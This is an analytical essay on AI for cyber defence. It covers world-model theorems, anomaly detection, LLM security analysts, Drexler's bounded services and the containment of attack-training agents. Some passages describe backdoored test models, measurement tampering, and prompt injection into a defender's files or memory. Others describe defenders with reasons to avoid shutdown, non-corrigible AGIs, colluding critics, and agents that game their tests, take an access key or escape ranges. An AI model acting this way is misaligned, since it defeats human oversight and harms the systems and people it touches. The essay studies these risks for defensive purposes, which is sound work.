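Attackers are already automating this work. Eurasia Review's *AI Is Shrinking The World's Cyber Defense Window* describes a campaign against PaperCut, a print management program. The attacker began work four days after the company's security notice and broke into the first victim less than four hours later. The attacker compromised at least 440 installations but gained full administrative control at only 12 of the organisations that investigators identified.

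AI can also slow defenders down by finding more flaws than they can handle. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* reports that the typical organisation faced about 50% more critical vulnerabilities than a year earlier, and that some bug-reporting programmes had closed because of the backlog. For example, a team that can repair 14 flaws a year will keep up with 11 new ones, but it will fall further behind every year if there are 16.

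Attackers have the clearest advantage when defenders have to test and deploy a fix. An attacker can try an unreliable exploit on thousands of systems and lose little if most attempts fail, whereas a defender whose fix fails may shut down a hospital. According to SC Media, changing a live system may require steps such as backups, a plan for undoing the change, approval and a scheduled maintenance window. AI could run many of the tests, but somebody still has to accept responsibility for the remaining risk. Fixes take even longer if technicians have to visit each site or manufacturers have to replace a chip.

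Temporary measures can avoid some of this delay. SC Media recommends deciding in advance who may restrict access to a vulnerable system or switch off one of its features while others test the permanent fix. Drexler similarly argues that people can choose the strategy and still allow a swift response. Cutting a server off from the internet can work before anyone has diagnosed the attack. A narrower measure, such as filtering a particular kind of request, keeps the service running but may leave a similar route open. People have to approve either kind of measure before they know what the attack will be, and a new kind of attack may require one that nobody thought to approve.

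## Does recognising an unforeseen attack require a general model of the world?

When a new attack gets past a defence, people usually work out what happened using knowledge the defence lacks. An analyst investigating the accountant's 900 downloads may know about audits, resignations and what a competitor would pay for the files. A defence that had to recognise such an attack by itself might need the same knowledge, and it is hard to say how much that would include.

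### The argument for yes

A defender can recognise an unfamiliar event as an attack only by predicting that it will lead to harm, because it doesn't match anything on a list of known attacks. If harm can come through any part of the world, the predictions must cover every part of the world. In June 2025, Ukraine attacked Russian airbases with drones launched from lorries. Nothing about a parked lorry is hostile, so a guard could have recognised the danger only by predicting that drones might take off from it. A guard who could make such predictions only about lorries would miss an attack launched from something else.

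A world model is an internal representation that lets a system predict what will follow from events and actions. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use the term for many different kinds of model, and that a world model need not capture every aspect of its environment. A detector that predicts how many files an accountant will download therefore has a very small world model. Several theorems appear to support the argument that recognising an unforeseen attack requires a far larger, general model.

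### Ashby's law of requisite variety

W. Ross Ashby was a pioneer of cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. His law applies to regulators, meaning anything that acts to keep outcomes acceptable despite disturbances. In this example, each response works against only one disturbance.

| Disturbance | Limit traffic | Lock the account | Restore a backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood of requests | Contained | Site down | Site down |
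| Stolen password | Files stolen | Contained | Files stolen |
| Encrypted disk | Files lost | Files lost | Contained |

A defender with all three responses can contain every disturbance. If one response is missing, one disturbance will do harm, however well the defender understands it. *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the general form as

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

where V(D) is the variety of disturbances, V(R) the variety of responses, V(E) the variety that remains in the outcomes, and K the variety that passive buffering removes. If we measure variety in bits, 64 disturbances make 6 bits and 8 responses make 3. With 1 bit of buffering, at least 2 bits remain, which means at least four different outcomes where the defender wanted one.

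The law assumes that the same response to two different disturbances produces two different outcomes. In many defences, however, one response works against many different attacks. The web server's check refuses every file name that leads outside the public folder, so a thousand spellings need only one response. The law still gives a reason to expect that some new attacks will need new responses, but it limits what a defender can do and implies little about what the defender must know. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Knowledge* adds that a regulator must know which response to choose. In the simplest case, this knowledge is a fixed list that pairs each disturbance with a response, as in a thermostat. Such a list doesn't help with an unforeseen attack, but neither law shows that the remedy is a model of the world.

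### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, made a stronger claim. Their regulator responds to the state of a system, and the state and the response together determine an outcome. They call a regulator optimal if it minimises the entropy of the outcomes, so that they vary as little as possible.

Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest optimal regulator always responds to the same state in the same way. Suppose that in some state it switched between two responses with different outcomes. It could make the outcomes less varied by choosing the response with the more common outcome more often, so it wouldn't be optimal. If the two responses had the same outcome, a simpler regulator would use only one of them. The response therefore depends only on the state, and this dependence is what they mean by a model.

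John Wentworth, a researcher on the theory of agents, argues in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* that the original paper's title is badly misleading. A regulator that merely copies its input would count as a model of the system, however complicated the system was. The proof also assumes that the regulator has perfect information about the system's state. A defender facing an unforeseen attack lacks this information, and the main difficulty is getting it, for example by finding out whether a thief has the accountant's password. Low entropy also doesn't guarantee safety, because a permanently down server has perfectly steady outcomes.

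Wentworth then gives conditions under which an optimal regulator must build a model. Information must arrive in at least two batches, and the regulator must store as little of the first as it can. The second batch sets the task, and the possible tasks must be varied enough that any two different beliefs about the system would call for different decisions in at least one of them. Which facts matter depends on the second batch, so the regulator has to keep everything the first batch revealed about the system's state.

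A detector that answers one fixed question doesn't meet the last condition. It needs only a running count to check whether an accountant has downloaded more than 100 files today. An investigator who might face any question about the accountant next month comes much closer to meeting it. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) takes a different approach and shows that an observer can interpret any successful regulator as having a model. This result is about how a regulator can be described, and it applies even to very simple regulators.

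### Adapting to many changes

The most relevant results come from Google DeepMind. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent that makes one decision from partial information, in an environment that may have been changed beforehand, for instance by fixing one variable at a certain value. They prove that if the agent decides nearly as well as possible after every such change, then in almost all cases its decisions are enough to reconstruct an approximate causal model, which describes which things influence which, and how strongly.

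The proof looks for the points at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose a guard decides each night whether to lock an archive. Locking costs 1, and leaving the archive open to a thief costs 10, so the guard should lock it whenever the chance of a thief is above 10%. Now tell the guard that a thief will certainly come on a share q of nights, and that the other nights are normal. If the guard starts locking the archive at q = 6.25%, then

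0.0625 + 0.9375p = 0.10

and p, the normal chance of a thief, is 4%. The guard never stated this number, but couldn't have chosen the right moment to switch without in effect knowing it. Richens and Everitt apply the same idea to every variable that influences the agent's success.

Their theorem covers classification, so it can apply to a detector that sorts events into attacks and harmless activity. However, it requires the best decision to depend on how likely things are in the environment. The accountant's downloads meet this condition, since the right response depends on how common thieves and audits are. The check on file names doesn't, because the server can determine exactly where a name leads and needs nothing else to make the right decision. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that the check needs a causal model, even though the check works against techniques that nobody listed.

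The theorem also concerns changes to variables already in the environment. Richens and Everitt say that adding new variables doesn't fit naturally into their framework. New classes of attack often arise from such additions, as when developers connected language models to other people's data. Richens and Everitt also exclude cases in which the agent's decision affects the environment, as a detector's decisions do when attackers react to them, although they expect that the result could be extended to these cases.

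The theorem assumes that the agent knows which change has occurred, but a defender isn't told what an attacker has changed. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) drops this assumption and studies agents that have only their own experience to go on. The difference doesn't weaken the case that a general model is required, because coping with a change takes at least as much knowledge when the agent isn't told what it is.

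### Achieving many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, look at agents that can pursue many different goals in one environment. A goal may have up to n steps, and the agent's chance of achieving it must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, an outsider can estimate it from the agent's choices with an error of at most

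√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The outsider estimates P by offering the agent a choice between two goals. Both require trying the action many times, but one requires at most k successes and the other requires more than k. The agent's first move commits it to one of them. If the agent's choice switches when k is around 30 in 100 attempts, the agent is acting as if P were about 30%.

The bound is much less informative about rare events. With n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error for an event with a 10% probability is at most about 4.5 percentage points. For an event with a 0.1% probability, it is at most about 0.47 points, nearly five times the probability. An agent could treat such an event as impossible and still meet the theorem's conditions. Attacks are often at least this rare, so the theorem gives a defender little assurance that the agent models them accurately.

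The result also assumes that the agent sees the whole environment, that the environment's rules never change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. These assumptions fit security badly, because attackers hide and change their methods, and a stolen secret can't be made secret again. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment and sometimes act at random. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) also allows for partial observation and requires good performance only on average. But Nayebi points out that no theorem of this kind can prove that an agent must distinguish between situations that its goals never test, and a defence's training may never have tested for an attack that nobody has thought of.

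Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action needs no world model. Even if it always chooses optimally, its choices give no information about the probabilities. A detector that judges each event separately resembles this agent more than the one in the main theorem. A defender who has to plan how to remove an intruder over several days is closer to the agent in the main theorem.

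In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved that a simple kind of suboptimal agent will fall below any fixed standard of performance on some sufficiently long goal. They propose checking an agent's world model one transition at a time, which would let a defender concentrate on the few steps that matter most, such as those at a chokepoint. For one such step, with P = 10%, n = 50 and δ = 0.05, their bound on the error is about 1.6 percentage points, compared with about 6.2 under the earlier theorem. But their procedure can't be used for an attack that nobody has seen, because it compares the agent's choices with the true probability, which must already be known.

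### The argument for no

Defences based on invariants, allowlists or measured harms don't require an understanding of the attacker. A lending service can cap withdrawals without predicting how a thief will get in, and a filter removes germs that no biologist has described. These defences stop an unforeseen attack without recognising it as one, which contradicts the first step of the argument that a general model is necessary.

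Somebody still had to understand the world well enough to choose what to guard. The designers of the file check knew what the server was for and which files were private, and they put that knowledge into a rule that a simple program can apply. The rule works as long as their understanding is correct. CryptoDrop could not discover that its designers had left out theft, but people could, because they knew about extortion and what companies would pay to avoid publicity.

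The argument that a general model is needed therefore seems stronger for the whole process of designing and revising defences than for each defence in use. Even in that process, the knowledge can be spread among many people and tools, as it is in Drexler's services.

### Looking for unusual internal reasons

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that Paul Christiano founded, has proposed a method that uses another system's knowledge. Suppose an AI system guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the camera will show. In training, the camera shows a diamond because the diamond is there. Later, a thief takes it and puts a photograph in front of the lens. The image looks normal, so an ordinary anomaly detector may find nothing wrong. But if the AI system understands the trick well enough to predict the image, its internal calculations should reach that prediction in an unusual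 way.

ARC's mechanistic anomaly detection would flag such cases. Researchers collect examples they trust and explain how the system's internal calculations produce a certain output in them. They then check whether the same explanation accounts for that output in each new case. This requires the monitored system, but not the detector, to have a model of photographs and thieves.

Finding the explanation is the hard part, and experimental results have been modest. In 2024, researchers at EleutherAI, another non-profit, tested the idea on language models trained to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in a question and to make systematic mistakes when the name was Bob. The detectors learned from questions with Alice's name and had to flag those with Bob's. Methods that traced how parts of the model contributed to an answer didn't consistently outperform simpler ones that looked only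 for unusual internal activity. Standard techniques easily detected images altered to fool an image classifier, but the researchers didn't test whether an attacker who knew about the detector could evade it.

Redwood Research reported similar results in 2023 for a related problem, detecting when an AI system has tampered with the measurements people use to judge it. Its methods beat simple alternatives on most of its datasets but fell short of the best possible performance. An unusual reason can be harmless, so even a perfect version of ARC's method would raise false alarms that somebody would have to investigate.

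### Language models as security analysts

Large language models have much broader knowledge than any earlier detector, so they might help narrow the semantic gap between unusual and hostile activity. For example, an analyst model could read an email about an audit and conclude that the accountant's downloads were legitimate.

In August 2025, Microsoft announced Project Ire, a system that uses language models and specialist tools to take a program apart and decide whether it is malicious, and reported two tests of it. In the first, on Windows drivers, it detected 83% of the malicious files and wrongly flagged 2% of the harmless ones. The second used nearly 4,000 files that Microsoft's other automated tools had been unable to classify, all created after the language models' training data ended. Project Ire detected 26% of the malicious files and wrongly flagged 4% of the harmless ones, and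 89% of the files it flagged were malicious.

The second test shows that a more general system can recognise some malicious software that specialised detectors can't. The comparison somewhat favours Project Ire, because Microsoft chose files on which the other tools had already failed. A new file may also use an old technique. The system still missed about three-quarters of the malicious files, so its knowledge was far from sufficient.

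The figure of 89% also depends heavily on the mix of files. Microsoft's three figures together imply that slightly more than half of the files were malicious. If only 1 in 1,000 had been malicious and the error rates had stayed the same, fewer than 1 in 100 alarms would have been correct. Broad knowledge doesn't remove the base-rate problem that Axelsson described. A system like this is more useful for examining cases already picked out by a detector that is cheaper to run than for watching everything.

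Tracing an attack through an organisation's records is a different skill. ExCyTIn-Bench, a 2025 benchmark from Microsoft researchers and their colleagues, tests it by having language-model agents search 57 tables of logs from eight simulated attacks and answer 589 questions about what happened. The best model in the original paper scored 0.368 on a scale from 0 to 1. Current models are much more capable than those of mid-2025 and would probably do better on both tests. But every ExCyTIn-Bench question is about an attack that took place, so a higher score wouldn't show how often a model raises false alarms.

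### Three meanings of "general"

"General" can refer to a system's broad knowledge, broad competence, or open-ended goals. These often go together in people, but a machine can have one without the others. Drexler's translator, for instance, has broad knowledge but only one task. A system with broad competence can perform many kinds of task, though it may stop after each one. If its goals are also open-ended, it has reason to look for the nearest unblocked strategy.

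The argument that recognising an unforeseen attack requires a general model of the world supports a need for broad knowledge, though less than it first appears to. To recognise unforeseen attacks by predicting their consequences, a defender needs to know about the parts of the world through which those attacks could come. How much knowledge this requires depends on the harm and on how well a guard at a chokepoint can replace prediction. The designers, or a system the defence consults, can also hold this knowledge.

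The theorems assume broad competence, so they don't show that it is needed. Richens and colleagues show that an agent that can achieve many goals must have learned a model of its environment. They don't show that anything with such a model must be able to achieve many goals, and they mention proposals for passive oracles, which would predict without acting as agents. Competence matters when a defender has to carry out an unfamiliar response, as Israeli tank crews did in 1973, but that is a separate requirement from recognising the attack.

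None of these results suggests that open-ended goals are necessary. The agents in the 2025 theorem are given their goals and have no reason to pursue anything further once they achieve them. An analyst model could likewise read the logs, judge whether the accountant's downloads were probably theft, and stop there. Giving it the authority to lock the account is a separate decision with its own risks.

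## What does broader coverage cost in boundedness?

The limits on a defence that matter most here are those on its knowledge, observation, authority to act, duration and freedom to redesign itself. Designers can loosen these one at a time. For example, when a company lets an analyst model lock accounts, the model gains authority but no new knowledge. Each change lets the defence stop some attacks it would otherwise miss, but also makes possible a failure that the tighter limit ruled out.

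### Knowledge

An analyst model with knowledge of audits, resignations and takeovers can interpret events that a download counter can only flag. Drexler considers such knowledge safe in itself if the task stays narrow, as in translation, but he leaves open how many other tasks are as easy to bound. He warns that the same knowledge could create enormous risks in an autonomous company that pursued profit without constraint.

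Broad knowledge also weakens two of the controls he proposes. One is to withhold information, because a system can't do a task that requires information it has never received, and it can't pass that information to other systems, however they communicate. The designer of a scheduling service can withhold passwords and be confident that the service won't leak them. But if a defender has to recognise unforeseen attacks, nobody can say in advance which information it won't need.

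The other control is to monitor which services a system uses. In Drexler's example, a system that organises food production would normally use food preparation and delivery services, so a request about making nerve poisons to put in food might trigger a warning. But an AI security analyst has good reason to ask about stolen passwords and malicious code every day, so those requests would be much weaker evidence that something had gone wrong.

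A defender that reads widely also gives attackers more ways to mislead it. A thief could send an email about a fictitious audit to explain the accountant's downloads, or hide a prompt injection in one of the files. Neither trick works on a detector that only counts downloads.

### Observation

Extra sensors help when an attack leaves no trace in the existing ones. They also create records worth stealing and give whoever controls the sensors power over the people they monitor. One company may be able to manage these risks, but they become much more serious if the defender is trying to protect a whole civilisation from attacks nobody has listed.

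Nick Bostrom's hypothesis in *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states have limited ability to prevent crimes, the world can't reliably solve its most serious coordination problems, and people have very diverse motives. Devastation means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade. Bostrom says it is still an open question whether the hypothesis is true.

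Nick Bostrom thinks that if the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, a general ability to stabilise the world would require far stronger preventive policing and global governance. The argument for surveillance is that each new technology might give small groups a different means of mass destruction, and guarding known chokepoints might not cover them all. That leaves the option of watching the people who could use them.

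This policing would have to be extremely reliable. Suppose one group a year tries to use such a weapon. If the police stop 99% of attempts, the chance of a century without a disaster is about 37%, and if they stop 99.9%, it is about 90%. If a million people could make the weapon and the police wrongly suspect 1 in 1,000 of them each year, there would also be 1,000 innocent suspects for every real group. This is Axelsson's base-rate problem applied to people instead of audit records.

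The surveillance Drexler describes is somewhat narrower, since it is meant to measure physical capability and not everything people say or do. He acknowledges that even impartial security services would raise deep questions about law and constitutional order, but he doesn't try to answer them.

### Authority to act

The Dutch vulnerability institute described earlier detected an attack within minutes but took most of a day to begin its response. A defender with authority to lock accounts or disconnect servers might have saved most of that time.

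It would also act on false alarms. At Axelsson's site, a detector that wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 harmless records raises about 100 false alarms a day. If each one locked an account, the site's few dozen users would each be locked out two or three times a day. Attackers could also exploit this authority, for example by faking a suspicious download to get the accountant locked out. Even the limited power to install new detection rules can do great harm, as the CrowdStrike failure showed.

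A defender that obeys people also takes on their legal limits. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, an essay about very powerful AI systems, points out that the people and companies in control would have to obey the law and be liable for what their systems did. A defensive system might therefore not be allowed to stop a hostile one if, for instance, that meant breaking into a stranger's computer that the attacker was using. Legislators could authorise some of these actions in advance, and police already seize servers under court orders. But an attacker doesn't have to wait for permission, and an unforeseen attack may call for a response that no law authorises.

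Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, is more pessimistic. In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, Byrnes (2022) argues that well-behaved AGIs (artificial general intelligences, meaning AI systems with roughly the full range of human abilities or more) would in many scenarios fail to protect the world from dangerous ones. Attack may be easier than defence, people may not trust the good systems enough to let them act, and the defenders may lack resources. In some cases the only adequate defence may be to stop anyone from creating a dangerous AGI.

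Byrnes doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would solve these problems. The other options he discusses are extreme, such as forcibly preventing anyone from creating AGI, or relying on friendly AGIs that aren't corrigible, meaning people can't readily correct them or shut them down. These AGIs could act without waiting for people to decide what to do, but people would lose their main remedy if the AGIs were wrong about who was dangerous.

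Drexler's alternative is to prepare defences before a hostile agent of comparable strength exists. This reduces the need for extreme authority, but it depends on having enough time. If strong planning services are widely available, someone may be able to connect a few of them into a dangerous agent soon after the services appear, before the defenders have finished preparing.

### Duration

A defender that starts afresh with each event can't detect an attack that develops over months. A long memory would help it notice the thief who gradually raises the accountant's download limit, but it would also preserve anything hostile an attacker put there, as in the attacks on AI agents' stored memory described earlier.

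A long-term goal carries a more serious risk than a long memory. Bostrom has argued that agents with different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. Drexler points out that this applies to goals that concern the future. A model asked to judge today's downloads gains nothing by avoiding a shutdown tomorrow, but a defender told to minimise intrusions over the next year would have a reason to avoid being shut down, because it can't stop intrusions while it is switched off.

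A company can often have the memory without the long-term goal. It can keep six months of logs in a separate store and give them each morning to a fresh copy of the analyst model, which reports anything suspicious and then stops. Drexler notes that digital systems make it easy to separate performing a single task from learning that accumulates over time.

Removing an intruder is harder to divide up, because it may take days and each step depends on the results of earlier ones. One service could write a plan and another could carry it out one step at a time, but the plan would contain the long-term aim. Someone would have to check that it didn't include, say, steps to stop staff from switching the defender off.

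### Freedom to redesign itself

A defender that can rewrite itself might close a gap within minutes because it doesn't have to wait for developers to build an update. But the new version runs untested, and an attacker who can influence the changes may be able to make the defender remove its own protections. The thief who raised the accountant's download limit exploited a very limited form of this ability, since that defender could adjust only one number.

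Drexler avoids self-modification by giving the work to separate development services. These need checking too, since a corrupted service could put a hidden flaw into every defence it built, much as the altered compiler did. He proposes having many different systems suggest designs and criticise one another's. He thinks they are unlikely to collude in deception if they are numerous, differ in their histories and information, and can't observe most of what the others do. Collusion is also harder if one defector is enough to expose it.

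The benefit depends on how different the critics are. If three critics each catch 80% of bad designs, and their mistakes are independent, only 0.8% of bad designs get past all three. But if 5% of bad designs exploit something that none of the critics understands, at least 5% get through, and adding more critics of the same kind won't help.

### Four designs

Designers can combine these limits in many ways. The table compares four designs, from the most tightly bounded to the least.

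| Design | Knowledge and observation | Authority to act | Duration and redesign | Unlisted attacks it may stop | Main new risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed detector | Listed signs, or a profile of normal activity, in one kind of data | Raises an alarm or blocks a match | Usually judges one event or a short period; people update it | Variants, and attacks that reuse a listed step or look unusual | False alarms, and misplaced confidence when there are none |
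| Outcome guard | One measurable harm at one boundary | Blocks or delays that harm | Usually acts on the current event or a recent total; people update it | Any method that has to cross the boundary | Blocks legitimate use, and may push attackers towards a different harm |
| Narrow defender with a general design service behind it | Narrow in the defender, broad in the service | The defender uses approved responses; the service proposes changes | The defender runs short tasks; tested versions replace one another | The same as its current detectors and guards, and later the new attacks that people or monitoring services report | A faulty or corrupted update reaches every copy |
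| General autonomous defender | Broad, from many sources | Chooses its own responses | Runs continuously and changes itself | Possibly a new kind of attack on its first appearance | A mistake, manipulation or harmful goal has all its powers behind it |

Putting a general design service behind a narrow defender keeps tight limits on the part that attackers can reach most easily. The service can run on a separate network, and people can test each proposal before installing it. But this arrangement adds delay, so the first victims of a new attack may get no protection. A general autonomous defender might protect them, but only if it recognises the attack, and a wide choice of responses doesn't help it do that.

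How much the delay matters depends on the harm. A company can usually survive the theft of a few files and improve its defences afterwards. But if the first successful attack could kill millions of people, a later update would be little use. The defenders would need a guard that already covered the harm or a system that could improvise.

### Ngo's dilemma

A general design service has to draw on many narrower services, and it isn't clear that these can work together well while remaining bounded. In *Comments on CAIS*, Richard Ngo describes a dilemma for Drexler's comprehensive AI services (CAIS) model. Services become harder to make safe as they become more powerful, but weaker services are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

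Ngo, an AI researcher who discussed the model with Drexler, doubts that complex tasks divide neatly. While writing his comments, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, revise it often and draw on wide background knowledge. He couldn't see how separate services would share this work. He also expects a system that learns its own internal organisation to perform better than one whose parts have roles people can understand.

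Investigating an attack often has the same difficulty. Suppose the accountant's theft is obvious only when five clues are combined, such as a resignation letter, an unusual login and a meeting with a competitor, and each clue is held by a different service. If each service recognises its clue as relevant and passes it on 80% of the time, the coordinator receives all five in about a third of cases. A single system that could read everything might do better, but it would need all the access the designers had tried to divide.

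The coordinating service may therefore need to be much less bounded than the others. Ngo argues that combining services for new tasks requires a broad understanding of the world. A service that allocated others on a large scale would probably also need to plan at a superhuman level and run for arbitrarily long periods, so that it could carry out and monitor complex plans. If it had goals of its own, it could use the other services to pursue them.

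He also expects companies to remove people from the process to save time and money. A chief executive adds nothing once they can no longer improve on one AI system's strategy or another's execution of it. The company might then combine the systems and give them an unlimited goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this is dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats.

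### Drexler's answer

Drexler answers the wider objection by arguing that broad capability need not bring open-ended goals. He divides coordination into tasks that each have a limited scope and an end, such as asking users what they want, choosing and configuring services, supplying resources, checking quality and installing upgrades. Each task could draw on very broad knowledge and still finish. The previous section's distinction between broad knowledge, broad competence and open-ended goals supports this argument.

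Drexler adds that stronger optimisation for a bounded task should constrain a system's behaviour more, because time spent on anything else is wasted. This is persuasive for translation, where it is fairly clear which activities fall outside the task. It is less persuasive for a defender whose job is to find attacks nobody has listed. If the defender explores an unfamiliar server or tests whether a password works elsewhere, it could be wasting time, breaching its limits or doing exactly what the job requires.

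He also concedes that some combinations of stable, bounded services could behave in unexpected and harmful ways. He thinks developers could learn to avoid them, which would be easier than confining a self-modifying agent that might act as an adversary. Ngo partly agrees, since he thinks a superintelligent system made of services would be significantly less likely to cause an existential catastrophe than a unified agent with open-ended goals. Much of their disagreement is about whether people would keep using bounded services once unified agents worked better.

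For a company's defences, the advantage of a unified agent may be smaller than Ngo expects. An outcome guard can limit losses while a slower set of services investigates, so the services don't have to match an attacking agent at every task. But this only works if the company has a suitable guard in place before the attack.

### The case for teaching defenders to attack

Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that defenders need agents with more dangerous abilities, at least in the laboratory. In their account, a tailored attack used to require so much skilled labour that criminals reserved it for valuable targets and used generic tools on everyone else. AI agents can adapt an attack to each victim cheaply, so criminals can profit even if most attempts fail.

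Suppose a small firm's data is worth $1,000 to a criminal. The criminal wouldn't pay an expert $5,000 to break in. But if an agent's attempt costs $2, the attacks make money on average when more than 1 in 500 succeeds. Firms that were never worth an expert's time become targets, even if the agents invent nothing new.

Zhuo and colleagues argue that the usual safeguards on AI models won't prevent this. Developers can remove harmful material from the training data, train a model to refuse, filter its output or restrict who may use it. But an attacker who runs an openly available model can retrain it and leave out the filters. Harmful plans can also consist of steps that each look innocent. Zhuo and colleagues conclude that defenders should train agents to find and exploit flaws in their own systems, so they can predict attacks and repair the weaknesses first.

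They propose three ways to contain such agents. Developers would test each version's offensive ability and assign it to a tier that determined where and how it could run. The agents would work only in audited cyber ranges, which are isolated copies of real systems, with restricted tools and tamper-evident records of all their actions. Developers would then use the results to produce patches, tests and separate agents that could detect and repair flaws but not attack, and would release only these defensive products.

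This is close to a narrow defender with a general design service behind it, except that the service includes a trained attacker. It should add the most coverage for new flaws and combinations that can occur in the copied systems. An agent could not discover Spectre in a range that left out the processor's timing behaviour. Attack and defence are also less separate than they seem, because a test that shows a flaw is gone may reveal how to exploit it on systems that haven't yet been patched.

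Zhuo and colleagues acknowledge that restricting these abilities to responsible researchers would be very difficult, and that training a model to behave well may not be enough. They think it too risky to assume that criminals will be slow to adopt unreliable agents or that AI progress will stall. Their caution about assuming a stall now looks justified. In February they wrote that agents might not routinely discover zero-days, but according to Anthropic, Mythos Preview was finding many by April.

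### Keeping attacking agents contained

The proposal depends heavily on keeping attacking agents inside their cyber ranges, but such agents don't always keep to their assigned task. Zhuo and colleagues mention research on hacking contests, which found that agents may exploit flaws in the test environment instead of solving the problem. Kettle's agents also found ways to pass his checks without a successful attack, and his system accidentally took a bank's access key.

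These examples don't measure how often an agent would break out of an isolated network. They are also only indirect evidence about defenders, because all these agents had offensive tasks. An agent told to break into one system is probably more likely to attack another than an agent told to review logs.

However, even rare escapes would matter for a laboratory that trains attackers, because training takes many runs. If an agent escaped its range in 1 run in 10,000, the laboratory could expect about ten escapes in 100,000 runs.

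A cyber range is itself an outcome guard. Its network boundary has to contain agents that are trained to find routes the range's designers missed, and each improvement in their training makes them harder to contain.
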